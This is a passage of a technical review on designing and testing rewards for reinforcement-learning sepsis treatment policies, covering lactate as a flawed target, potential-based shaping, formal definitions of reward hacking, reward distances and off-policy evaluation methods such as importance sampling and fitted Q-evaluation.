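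Doctors also give adrenaline as a drug. *Lactate in cardiogenic shock* reports on a trial in patients whose hearts were failing after a heart attack, in which lactate was about twice as high on adrenaline as on norepinephrine. This could mislead a learned policy because the standard dose grid puts all vasopressors on one scale. If some patients in the records received adrenaline, higher vasopressor doses may seem to cause rising lactate for a reason unrelated to oxygen.

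Lactate also rises when the body, mainly the liver and kidneys, is slow to remove it. *Effects of dexmedetomidine and esmolol on systemic hemodynamics and exogenous lactate clearance* describes an animal experiment in which researchers induced shock with a bacterial toxin. Within an hour, the animals' lactate clearance had fallen to 10% of normal. Poor blood flow to the liver didn't explain the drop, so more fluid would not obviously fix it. Bakker and Singer list other causes of high lactate, including the diabetes drug metformin, vitamin B1 deficiency, and large infusions of fluids that contain lactate. *Lactate*, another review, adds asthma inhalers and rapid breathing, even from a panic attack.

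Lactate can also improve for a bad reason. *β1-blocker in sepsis* reports that esmolol, a drug that slows the heart, significantly lowered lactate in patients with sepsis while reducing oxygen delivery to their tissues. A lactate reward would give esmolol credit without any evidence that the tissues were better supplied, though this does not mean the drug is harmful.

### What happened when doctors aimed for normal lactate

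The ANDROMEDA-SHOCK trial (2019) tested lactate as a target in 424 patients with septic shock, enrolled in five Latin American countries between March 2017 and March 2018 (*Systematic assessment of fluid responsiveness during early septic shock resuscitation*). For eight hours, doctors treating one group aimed to normalise lactate or lower it by 20% every two hours. Doctors treating the other group aimed to normalise capillary refill time, meaning that a fingertip regained its colour within three seconds after being pressed.

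Doctors followed the same steps in both groups until patients reached their group's target. They first gave 500 ml of fluid every half hour to patients whose circulation responded to it. If that wasn't enough, they tried raising blood pressure in patients with a history of hypertension, and then a drug to strengthen the heartbeat. The two groups therefore differed mainly in the measurement doctors used to decide when to stop, which makes the trial unusually relevant to the choice of a reward.

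By day 28, 43.4% of the lactate group and 34.9% of the capillary refill group had died. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so the trial did not prove that targeting lactate increases mortality, but it gave no evidence that lactate was the better target.

In *A lactate-targeted resuscitation strategy may be associated with higher mortality*, Kattan, Hernández and colleagues (2020) looked for the reason in the data from the 184 patients whose refill was normal two hours into the trial. Blood was reaching these patients' skin, so any remaining lactate probably had a source other than poor blood flow. Among them, 33 of 82 patients in the lactate group died (40%), compared with 23 of 102 in the refill group (23%). The lactate group had also received more extra fluid (a median of 1,000 ml against 500 ml), and more of them had received the heart drug (16% against 3%). In patients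 whose lactate had reached its target by two hours, deaths did not differ significantly between the groups.

In these patients, lowering lactate and restoring the circulation call for different treatment, though in nearly all others they call for the same one. The patients are therefore comparable to the maze levels in which the cheese had moved. Doctors who kept trying to lower their lactate gave them fluids and drugs they may not have needed.

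The evidence is only suggestive. Kattan and colleagues chose the comparison after the trial, and they grouped patients by a measurement that two hours of different treatment could already have affected, which undoes some of the benefit of randomisation. They also note that among patients whose refill was normal from the start, deaths did not differ significantly. However, the two groups had nearly identical severity scores, and the refill group had more lung infections (36% against 22%), which carried a higher risk of death. After adjustment for such factors, the odds of death were still 3.3 times as high in the lactate group (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 7.1).

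A larger successor, ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2 (2025), compared treatment guided by capillary refill with usual care in 1,467 patients. The refill group did better on a combined measure of death, time on organ support and length of hospital stay, but deaths by day 28 were almost equal, and the advantage came mostly from less time on organ support. Because usual care had no fixed lactate target, the trial doesn't settle whether targeting lactate harms patients.

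Guidelines have supported targeting lactate more than this evidence might suggest. When Kattan and colleagues wrote in 2020, the Surviving Sepsis Campaign recommended normalising it. The 2021 edition, the last before the current one, suggested using treatment to lower a raised lactate and added capillary refill as a further guide, both as weak recommendations. In 2026, Bakker and Singer advised restoring the circulation first. If lactate then stays high in a patient with good blood flow, they advise looking for another cause and considering whether more treatment would do harm.

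A learned policy could not easily follow that advice, because the patient variables that Raghu and colleagues list include liver and kidney tests but not capillary refill or metformin use. Adding a lactate penalty to such a policy's score would favour treating all high readings alike. Lactate is still worth having as an alternative reward. A worse lactate score is a reason to examine the patients whose lactate rose, but only weak evidence that the policy is harming them.

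### Letting a language model write the reward

Given how arbitrary the hand-made rewards are, Xu and colleagues tried handing the job to a language model. Their system, medR, first gives the model a statistical summary of every measurement in the records, including how often it is missing and how it correlates with death. The model repeatedly picks the measurements that matter for the disease, a majority vote decides, and clinicians check the result. The model then writes the reward as computer code in this form:

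$$R = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) - \lambda\,C(a_t)$$

Here Φ is a health score that is higher when the chosen measurements are closer to normal. It gives less weight to old readings, since a normal heart rate from 12 hours ago is poor evidence about the present, and it shrinks over time to discourage needlessly long stays. *C* is the cost of the treatment, and λ sets how much that cost matters. The reward doesn't include survival. The team uses survival afterwards, along with checks on stale data and excessive treatment, to choose among the many versions the model writes.

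The survival check tests whether patients with a higher total reward were more likely to live and to keep a stable SOFA score. As printed, the formula counts any large change from the SOFA score at admission as bad, even an improvement. A more serious problem is that the check measures correlation in patients treated by doctors. A reward for low lactate would pass easily, but ANDROMEDA-SHOCK gives reason to doubt low lactate as a target.

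Xu and colleagues tested medR on sepsis, mechanical ventilation and dialysis. They scored all the policies with a separate reward that was written by a different language model, DeepSeek-R1, and not used in training. For sepsis, the best medR policy scored −12.4, a policy trained on SOFA alone −13.1, one trained on survival alone −45.3, and the clinicians −54.5. The confidence intervals for the first two overlap, so medR's advantage over SOFA alone is uncertain. In dialysis, the intervals for all the trained policies overlap heavily. The survival policy's poor result in sepsis is also hard to interpret, because nobody has shown that DeepSeek-R1's reward measures a patient's interests better than survival does.

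Xu and colleagues write that no guidelines exist for designing clinical rewards. In *Reward the Reward Designer*, Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup consider reward design the bottleneck for this use of reinforcement learning. They want researchers to benchmark rewards and publish them as contributions in their own right.

Even a small reporting rule would help, such as stating each penalty as an equivalent increase in the chance of dying. In Raghu and colleagues' formula, survival and death differ by 30 points. Before discounting, a lactate rise of 1 mmol/L therefore carries the same penalty as a 5-percentage-point increase in the chance of dying, and a one-point rise in SOFA the same as a 0.4-percentage-point increase. Intensive care doctors may not agree on the right figures, but they could debate these, which is difficult when a paper gives only −2 and −0.125.

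## How should a sound policy's score change when the reward changes?

A policy can score worse under a new reward without being any worse for patients. In many re-specification tests, a sound policy should score lower, so researchers need to decide in advance how large a drop to expect. Simple arithmetic gives the expected change in some cases, and a theorem from 1999 gives it exactly in others.

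### When the better policy loses

Suppose the reward is +15 for survival and −15 for death, as at the last step of Raghu and colleagues' formula, and there is no discounting. Under policy A, 80% of patients survive, so its average score is 0.80 × 15 − 0.20 × 15 = 9.0. Under policy B, 78% survive, and the average score is 8.4.

Researchers then add a lactate penalty. The average patient incurs 3 penalty units under policy A and 1 under policy B, perhaps because B gives more fluid than A when lactate is high. If each unit lowers the score by *w* points, A scores 9.0 − 3*w* and B scores 8.4 − *w*.

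| Weight *w* on lactate | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 8.4 |
| 0.2 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| 0.3 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 1.0 | 6.0 | 7.4 |

The policies tie at a weight of 0.3. Above that B leads, although A still saves more patients.

Survival and death are 30 points apart, so 0.3 points equals one percentage point of survival. Compared with B, A incurs two more units of lactate penalty and saves two more patients in every 100. Researchers who choose a weight above 0.3 are therefore treating one unit of lactate penalty as worse than one extra death per 100 patients. A has still done what its designers trained it to do. B is the better policy by the researchers' standard if they have a good reason for that weight; otherwise, they have chosen a bad weight.

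The size of the drop in score is even less informative than the ranking. A penalty only subtracts points, so every policy that incurs it scores lower. At a weight of 0.2, for example, A loses 0.6 points and is still ahead.

### Changes that should make no difference

Multiplying a reward by a positive number changes the policies' scores but not their ranking. If the reward were +100 for survival and −100 for death, policy A would score 60 and policy B would score 56.

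Adding the same number of points to every step is harmless in a discounted task that never ends, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. But hospital stays end at different times. An extra point for every four-hour step would favour policies that keep patients in intensive care longer, while deducting a point would favour policies that shorten the stay, even if it ends in death.

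A less obvious change is safe. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) start from a potential Φ, which is any function that gives each state a number. It might be a rough measure of how well the patient is. The designer adds the discounted potential of the new state to each step's reward and subtracts the potential of the old state:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

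This is potential-based shaping, and Ng and colleagues proved that it leaves the best policy unchanged. The reason is that whatever potential one step adds for the new state, the next step subtracts again. Over a stay of *T* steps, only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential at the end is zero, shaping changes every policy's score by the same amount, because a policy does not affect the state in which patients arrive. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that this amount is the negative of the average potential on arrival. The whole ranking of policies therefore stays the same.

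Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of term a designer might add at each step changes the best policy in at least one environment. Intensive care may not be such an environment, but the designer would have to show that separately.

Shaping can still affect what a program learns from limited data, because the speed of learning depends on the potential, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. Two policies trained on equivalent rewards may therefore give different doses. This difference is useful in a retraining study because it shows how much policies vary when their rewards are equivalent.

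### A lactate term that nearly cancels

A reward for falling lactate comes close to potential-based shaping. Let the potential be −*w* times the patient's lactate *L*. Without discounting, each step earns *w* times the old lactate minus the new one, and the whole stay earns

$$w\,(L_{\text{first}} - L_{\text{last}})$$

A patient whose lactate is 6 mmol/L on arrival and 2 at the end earns 4*w*, regardless of the values in between, while one who goes from 6 to 5 earns *w*. The term therefore still rewards a low final lactate and can change which policy is best.

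The remedy is to set the potential to zero once the stay is over. The closing step then adds *w* times the last lactate to the score. The patient who ended at 2 gets another 2*w* and the one who ended at 5 gets 5*w*, so both finish with 6*w*. The extra points for the higher last reading cancel the advantage the other patient had already gained, so they don't reward a worse outcome.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example of what happens without this correction. One choice earns 100 points and leads to an end state with a potential of 10. The other earns nothing and leads to an end state with a potential of 1,000. Before discounting, the second choice scores higher, 1,000 to 110.

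The same arithmetic applies to the medR reward, which combines changes in a health score with a treatment cost. The intermediate health scores cancel, so the policy can gain only by improving the final score or by treating less. Fixing the final potential at zero, as the theorem requires, would leave only the treatment cost to influence the policy, so the best policy would be to give as little treatment as possible.

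### Why the tanh version depends on the path

Raghu and colleagues' own lactate term does not cancel in this way, because the tanh function shrinks large changes more than small ones. Suppose a patient's lactate jumps by 6 mmol/L in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next six. With their weight of −2, the total is

$$-2\tanh(6) + 6\times 2\tanh(1) \approx -2.0 + 9.1 = +7.1$$

Lactate ends where it began, so a linear term would have given zero. The reward for the reverse path, with six rises of 1 and then a fall of 6, is −7.1.

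A gain of 7.1 points is worth almost 24 percentage points of survival before discounting. A policy probably couldn't produce such spikes at will with fluids and vasopressors. The more realistic problem is that two policies with the same survival and the same first and last lactate might differ in score by several points only because lactate fell more gradually under one of them.

Even the length of a time step affects the reward. A fall of 2 mmol/L over four hours earns 1.9 points as a single step, but 3.0 points as two two-hour steps with a fall of 1 mmol/L in each.

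In the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes an earlier example of this kind of loophole, a simulated bicycle that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in the 1990s. The program received extra reward for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles that kept earning that reward. With potential-based shaping, no policy can gain by going round a loop, according to Bahrpeyma (2026) in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Some steps in the loop may earn extra reward, but other steps cancel it out.

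Riachi and colleagues point out that Raghu and colleagues' formula is not potential-based, and neither is a later sepsis reward that uses changes in the predicted risk of death. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the policy with the highest total score under either reward is also the best for survival.

### When improving one reward lowers another

If two rewards are not equivalent, they can rank policies differently. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

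$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Here *J*₁ and *J*₂ are a policy's average return under each reward. Policies A and B meet this condition when one reward is survival alone and the other is survival plus a lactate term with a weight above 0.3.

Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the reward never ranks a less useful cleaning plan above a more useful one. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is twice as useful. Leaving something out of a reward is therefore sometimes safe, but it can be hard to tell when.

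The robot has only eight possible plans, but a treatment policy can choose among doses at random, with any probabilities, so there are infinitely many possible policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that for this larger set, two rewards avoid conflict only if they rank all policies alike or if one of them gives every policy the same score. Considering only policies that are nearly the best under one reward doesn't remove the problem.

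So if a lactate reward is not equivalent to survival, some change of policy will improve lactate and reduce survival, and finding one is unsurprising. The theorem does not establish how many more patients would die or whether training would ever lead to that change, and Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. A re-specification test also compares only a few finished policies, and in any finite set of policies that behave differently, some non-equivalent rewards do not conflict. For example, A still scores higher than B under the lactate-penalised reward at a weight of 0.2.

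Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a looser definition of reward hacking, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses. The substitute reward must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, which rules out substitutes such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Hacking occurs when the best policy for the substitute earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

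In medicine, the natural reference is the clinicians' policy. A policy trained to lower lactate would meet this definition if it saved fewer patients than the clinicians did, but not if it saved more than they did and fewer than a policy trained to improve survival.

### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

Researchers may want to know whether two rewards are nearly equivalent before they train a policy. Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't help, because doubling a reward changes its values a great deal without changing how it ranks policies.

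Comparing the policies trained on each reward can also mislead. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who ranks three destinations and a program that learns a reward with the second and third swapped. The program goes to the first destination, as the user wants. If that destination becomes unreachable, it goes to the user's third choice instead of the second.

Their alternative is a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first converts each reward into a standard version without shaping:

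$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters are actions and states drawn at random. Any potential in *R* cancels out of this expression. The next step is to calculate the correlation ρ between the two standard rewards over many transitions. The distance is

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$$

It is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

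A small EPIC distance between two rewards limits how much a policy that is best for one can lose on the other, but the limit is loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is at least 1,600 times the product of the distance and the size of the reward, so only a tiny distance is reassuring.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a family of distances between rewards that also account for how the environment responds to each action. A STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies alike. It also gives both a lower and an upper limit on the worst possible loss. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a scale on which 0 means that two rewards put policies in the same order, 1 means the opposite order, and 0.5 means the orders are unrelated. Almost all pairs of rewards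 are about 0.5 apart.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues tested their approach on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with actual regret was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for EPIC. They then compared four rewards with the true reward on a simulated robot arm. They expected a shaped version of the true reward to be equivalent to it, a reward with a second target to be similar, a random reward to be unrelated and a negated reward to be opposite. The estimated distances increased in that order, from 0.90 to 1.26, 1.38 and 1.71. The first should have been 0, and the team thinks sampling noise probably inflated it.

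Reward functions are harder to compare using hospital records. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers reward distances particularly suitable for stored data because they don't require training a policy. However, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, found that one such distance, EPIC, can be very inaccurate when the data contain only a small share of the possible transitions.

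In the AI Clinician's data, for example, 750 patient groups and 25 actions allow about 14 million combinations of state, action and next state. The 17,083 admissions, with at most 18 steps each, could cover at most about 2% of them. Many of the missing combinations may be medically impossible, but no one can tell which from the records alone.

Nyanhongo and colleagues designed a reward distance that works better with such gaps and tested it on several datasets, including the intensive care database MIMIC-IV. For sepsis, reward distances seem more useful for sorting candidate rewards than for predicting how many points a policy will lose.

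### Two comparisons to report

A score under a new reward needs something to compare it with. One comparison is the gap to the clinicians' policy. The other is regret against a policy trained on the new reward. If π is the finished policy, *R′* the new reward, π<sub>c</sub> the clinicians' policy and π<sub>new</sub> the policy trained on *R′*, they are

$$\text{gap} = V^{R'}(\pi) - V^{R'}(\pi_{c}) \qquad\qquad \text{regret} \approx V^{R'}(\pi_{\text{new}}) - V^{R'}(\pi)$$

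*Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a similar pair of comparisons for a simpler problem, in which a program repeatedly makes the same kind of choice. It compares the program's performance with the best option and with the average result in the old data.

Suppose that the doctors in the earlier example save 76% of patients and incur 2 units of lactate penalty. On survival alone they score 7.8, so policy A leads them by 1.2 points. With a lactate weight of 0.5, they score 6.8 and A scores 7.5, so A's lead shrinks to 0.7. A still outscores current practice under the new reward, but if B is the policy trained on that reward, A falls short of B by 0.4, which is A's regret. The lead is equivalent to 2.3 percentage points of survival, and the regret to 1.3.

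The sign in front of regret is "≈" because the new policy may not be the best possible one. If its training went badly, the old policy might even score higher, and the estimated regret would be negative. Researchers also have to estimate all these values from old records, which introduces more error.

### A panel of rewards with predictions

Researchers can easily explain away a surprising score under a single alternative reward. A more demanding test uses several kinds of reward, and the team writes down a prediction for each before seeing any scores. For a policy trained on survival, the panel might look like this:

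| Kind of reward | Examples | Prediction for a sound policy | Possible reasons if the prediction fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent rewards | ±100 instead of ±15; lactate shaping with a final potential of zero | The ranking stays the same, and scores change by a known factor or amount | A coding error or an unreliable estimate |
| Better measures of the same goal | Survival at 90 days instead of survival to the end of intensive care; days alive and out of hospital | The policy keeps most of its lead over the clinicians' policy | A training reward that measured the goal badly |
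| Different goals | A penalty for high lactate or for heavy treatment | The policy has some regret, which does not shrink as the penalty's weight grows | Goals that call for the same treatment in these patients; a policy that already served the other goal; poor training or estimates |

Researchers can use **equivalent rewards** to check the test itself. If patients arrive with an average lactate of 3 mmol/L and the shaping weight is 0.5, every policy's score should rise by 1.5 points before discounting. If one policy gains 1.5 and another gains 4, the researchers need to fix a problem before interpreting any other results.

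**Better measures of the same goal** are the strictest test of a survival policy, because a sound policy should still score well on them. If the policy's lead at the end of intensive care disappears by 90 days, the training reward probably measured survival too early. Unrelated deaths can shrink the lead somewhat, so the team needs to say beforehand how much of it the policy should keep.

When rewards represent **different goals**, changing the reward should reveal a trade-off. If a policy is the best for survival, its regret against the best policy for the combined reward is zero when lactate has zero weight, and can only stay level or grow as that weight rises. Estimating how much regret to expect at a given weight requires clinical as well as statistical judgment.

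The team should choose that weight before seeing the scores, because it can change which policy scores higher. In the example, policy A falls behind policy B at a weight of 0.3 and behind the doctors at 1.2. If clinicians can't agree on a weight, the team can report these crossing points instead.

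## How can a finished policy be scored under a new reward from old patient records?

Researchers have to use off-policy evaluation to estimate each policy's score, which a re-specification test treats as known in theory. The estimation error can easily be larger than the effect the test is meant to detect.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the policy, along with the code that turns a patient's record into a state. A new clustering or a new way of filling gaps would change the doses.
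2. Take patients who played no part in training or choosing the policy, and calculate the new reward for every step of their records.
3. Add up each patient's discounted rewards and average the totals. Doctors treated these patients, so the average estimates the value of the clinicians' policy directly.
4. Estimate the value of the frozen policy for the same patients by off-policy evaluation.
5. Draw many random samples from these patients, with replacement, and repeat steps 3 and 4 on each. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the gap between the two policies is. Each draw has to take a whole patient, because the steps of one stay are not independent.
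6. Repeat the procedure with other estimators, and with policies that the same method produces from other random starting points.

Step 6 guards against the instability that Gottesman and colleagues found between random starting points.

Step 4 causes most of the trouble. Researchers mainly use three methods for it.

### Weighted importance sampling

Weighted importance sampling (WIS) uses only returns that real patients earned, and it gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy would have done. The weight of patient *i* is a product over all the steps of the stay, and the estimate is a weighted average:

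$$w_i=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_c(a_t\mid s_t)}\qquad\qquad \hat V_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here π is the frozen policy, π<sub>c</sub> is the clinicians' policy and *G* is the patient's discounted total reward. Records show what doctors did but not how likely they were to do it, so researchers must estimate π<sub>c</sub>, for example from how often doctors gave each dose to similar patients.

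Suppose four patients each have two treatment steps, with two possible doses at each step. Doctors chose each dose half the time. The policy gives its preferred dose with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. Each step where the doctor gave the policy's preferred dose multiplies the patient's weight by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and any other step multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Survival earns +15 and death −15, without discounting. The new reward also subtracts a lactate penalty.

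| Patient | Steps where the doctor gave the preferred dose | Weight | Survival score | Lactate penalty | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | 2.56 | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | First | 0.64 | −15 | 2 | −17 |
| 3 | Second | 0.64 | 15 | 2 | 13 |
| 4 | Neither | 0.16 | 15 | 2 | 13 |

When the reward counts only survival, the doctors average 7.5 and the policy's estimate is 10.2. Under the new reward, the doctors score 4.5 and the policy about 5.6, so its lead shrinks from 2.7 points to 1.1. Patient 1 accounts for 64% of the weight in the policy's estimate. If that patient had died, the policy's survival estimate would have been −9.0.

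### How the usable patients run out

Researchers measure this dependence on a few patients with the effective sample size, a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of patients if all the weights are equal. In the example it is 2.2 out of 4, or 54%. Each extra step multiplies the weights again, so the same mild disagreement would reduce the effective sample size to about 1.8% of the number of patients after 13 steps. A policy that names a single dose for each state reduces it even further, because a patient's weight becomes zero if the recorded treatment departs from the policy even once.

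Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 test patients. For their learned policy, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. Even for a policy that always gave the doctors' most common dose, only 167 did. Counting every patient with a non-zero weight can give a higher number than Kish's formula, since some of those 25 may have had very small weights.

Even a large dataset can yield a small effective sample size. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drugs that prevent blood clots in stroke patients, drew on a registry of 129,000 people. In one evaluation, the effective sample size was 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.21%; the commonly recommended minimum is 10%. The largest single weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴.

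The patients who remain also tend to have short stays, because a short stay gives the policy and the doctors fewer chances to disagree. Gottesman and colleagues' 25 usable patients stayed for 3.7 steps on average, compared with 13 for the whole group. This can badly distort the policy's score under a new reward. Suppose the reward deducts one point for every step with high lactate, and half of all steps have it. The average deduction would be about 1.9 points for the patients who count towards the policy's score and 6.5 for everyone. The policy would seem to beat the doctors by more than 4 points only because its patients went home, or died, early.

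One common remedy is to cap the weights, which reduces the estimate's variance but biases it. Another, suggested by Gottesman and colleagues, is to evaluate a softened policy that gives several doses some probability. They think doctors might prefer such a policy because it leaves them a choice. Softening changes the policy being scored, though, so researchers who use it should soften the same way under every reward.

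### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) doesn't need patients whose whole course matches the policy. It learns a function *Q*(*s*, *a*), which predicts the total reward if a patient in state *s* receives dose *a* now and the policy chooses every later dose. It works backwards from the last step, where only the immediate reward remains. At each earlier step, a regression learns to predict this target from the state and the dose the doctor gave:

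$$y_t = r'_t+\gamma\sum_a \pi(a\mid s_{t+1})\,Q_{t+1}(s_{t+1},a)$$

The first term is the new reward in the record. The second is the predicted value of whatever the policy would do next. If a step earned −1 and the prediction for the next state is 9, the target is 8 before discounting. Once the regression reaches the first step, the policy's estimated value is the average prediction for the doses it would give to arriving patients:

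$$\hat V_{\text{FQE}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_a \pi(a\mid s^i_0)\,Q_0(s^i_0,a)$$

The "direct method", as Luo and colleagues define it, uses a *Q* function for the clinicians' policy. It therefore estimates what would happen if the learned policy chose one dose and clinicians chose the rest, rather than if it chose every dose. A team that reports a direct method needs to state which policy its *Q* function is for.

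FQE's estimates vary less than WIS's, but they depend on predictions for doses that doctors rarely gave. A simple precaution is to calculate the highest possible score and compare the estimate with it. In Gottesman and colleagues' data, perfect survival would have been worth about 50 points at the average length of stay. A related method, which predicts how patients change from step to step, estimated their learned policy's score at about 70. The policy could have reached that score only if every patient had survived and left in under six steps.

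### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation starts from the FQE prediction and corrects it with what happened to real patients. It also works backwards through each stay:

$$\hat V_t=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s_t)\,Q(s_t,a)+\rho_t\Big(r'_t+\gamma \hat V_{t+1}-Q(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

Here ρ is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities at that one step, such as the 1.6 or 0.4 in the example above. Suppose the model predicts 8 for the policy's choice and 10 for the dose the doctor gave, but the rewards that followed totaled 15. With a ratio of 1.6, the estimate becomes 8 + 1.6 × (15 − 10) = 16.

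The method is called doubly robust because, with enough data, its estimate is right if either the *Q* function or the estimated probabilities of the clinicians' choices are right. In sepsis, both may be wrong. All three methods also assume that the state contains everything that influenced both the dose and the outcome, and there is no formula for checking this.

Gottesman and colleagues' learned policy seemed to do better than the doctors under a weighted doubly robust estimator, but not under a weighted estimator without a model. They point out that the model's optimistic bias carries over into the doubly robust estimate.

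Disagreement between estimators is therefore worth reporting, and it can depend on the reward. The stroke study required its doubly robust and FQE estimates to agree within 0.02. They differed by 0.055 under its standard reward and by 0.007 under a reward adjusted for confounding. Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it, because if both estimates use the same *Q* function and the researchers have capped the weights, the doubly robust correction may be too small to expose a bad model.

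The choice of estimator can determine whether opposite treatments get clearly different scores from the same data. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) compares always giving intravenous fluid in sepsis with never giving it, using a SOFA-based score where lower is better. One estimator gave 66.3 for always and 67.2 for never, with widely overlapping 95% confidence intervals. Another, designed for records with hidden actions, gave 62.1 for always and 68.6 for never, and the intervals did not overlap.

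### What has to be recalculated

WIS weights depend on the two policies and not on the reward, so researchers can calculate them once. A frozen policy's effective sample size is therefore the same under every reward in the panel, including survival and lactate.

FQE has to fit a new *Q* function, because its existing one predicts the old reward. Any *Q* function learned during the policy's training also has to be refitted for the same reason.

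There is a shortcut when the new reward is a weighted sum of fixed parts. Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, write the value of a policy as

$$V^{\pi}=w\cdot\mu^{\pi}$$

where *w* lists the weights and μ lists the average discounted total of each part under the policy. Policy A in the earlier example, with its score of 9.0 − 3*w*, is a case of this. A team can estimate the survival total and the lactate total once, then work out the score for any weight and find where two policies tie. If the team changes a part itself, for example by moving the lactate threshold from 4.0 to 2.0 mmol/L, it has to estimate that part again.

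### Missing lactate readings

Hospitals nearly always know whether a patient left alive, but a lactate reward needs a reading at every step. Doctors order lactate tests when they are worried, so sicker patients tend to have more readings, and many four-hour steps have none. Researchers fill the gaps, which creates changes in lactate that nobody measured.

Suppose a patient's lactate is 4.0 mmol/L on arrival and 2.0 twelve hours later, with no readings in between. If researchers carry the last reading forward, the values are 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 and 2.0, and the lactate term in Raghu and colleagues' formula adds 1.9 points. If they draw a straight line between the readings, the values are 4.0, 3.3, 2.7 and 2.0, and the same term adds 3.5 points. Under the formula's weights, the difference is equivalent to about 5 percentage points of survival. The straight line also fills in earlier values using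 a reading that had not yet been taken.

Carrying readings forward is especially harmful when the reward penalizes a high level. A patient may have a reading of 4.5 and then improve so clearly that nobody repeats the test. In the filled-in record, the patient's level stays above 4.0 until discharge.

Leaving out the steps without readings can also bias the estimate, because the missing values differ systematically from the recorded ones. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, tested this on data from 13,943 patients with sepsis. They rewarded a falling SOFA score, which was available at every step, and deleted between 20% and 80% of the rewards in a way that depended on their values. This let them compare each method's estimate with FQE on the complete data. Ignoring the gaps and filling them by ordinary regression both gave biased estimates,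 and the bias grew as more rewards went missing.

Wei and colleagues' own method did best. It uses the steps with a recorded reward to learn how the patient's next state reflects that reward, then uses the next state to estimate the reward where it is missing. Lactate is a harder case than the one they tested, because a missing lactate reading also leaves the next state incomplete. The method would have to rely on other signs, such as blood pressure. They also designed the pattern of deletions, and the gaps doctors leave may follow patterns that are harder to handle.

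A team without such a method can at least fill in the missing readings in two different ways and report both scores. It can also report the share of steps that have a real reading at both the start and the end.

### Doses and readings in the wrong order

Even real readings are misleading if researchers attach them to the wrong dose. Suppose a patient's lactate is 2 in the morning and 5 at 13:00, and a doctor starts norepinephrine at 13:30. The high reading and the drug both fall in the same four-hour step, from 12:00 to 16:00.

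If the state includes all the readings from the same time step as the dose, some may have been taken after the drug started to work. The policy then appears to choose doses using information that no doctor had at the time. The usual remedy is to take the state from the previous step, but the record can then show a doctor giving norepinephrine to a patient with a lactate of 2, followed by a rise to 5. Raghu and colleagues' reward term would deduct almost 2 points for the drug, even though the doctor gave it because of that rise.

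A reward given only for survival at the end would not include this deduction, so rescoring with lactate can add an error that was smaller or absent in the original score.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often such reversals happen with insulin in intensive care. They paired glucose readings with the changes in insulin that followed. Sorting the records into fixed time windows and taking the state from the previous window reversed the apparent order of more than 70% of these pairs, and longer windows reversed more of them.

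They then tested the consequences by running the finished policies on 30 virtual patients with diabetes. All the policies trained on four-hour windows did worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions they had learned from. FQE on data with these fixed windows predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved. FQE was reasonably accurate on the original, irregularly timed data. Holding patients back for testing would not have caught the problem, because their records would have been grouped into the same windows.

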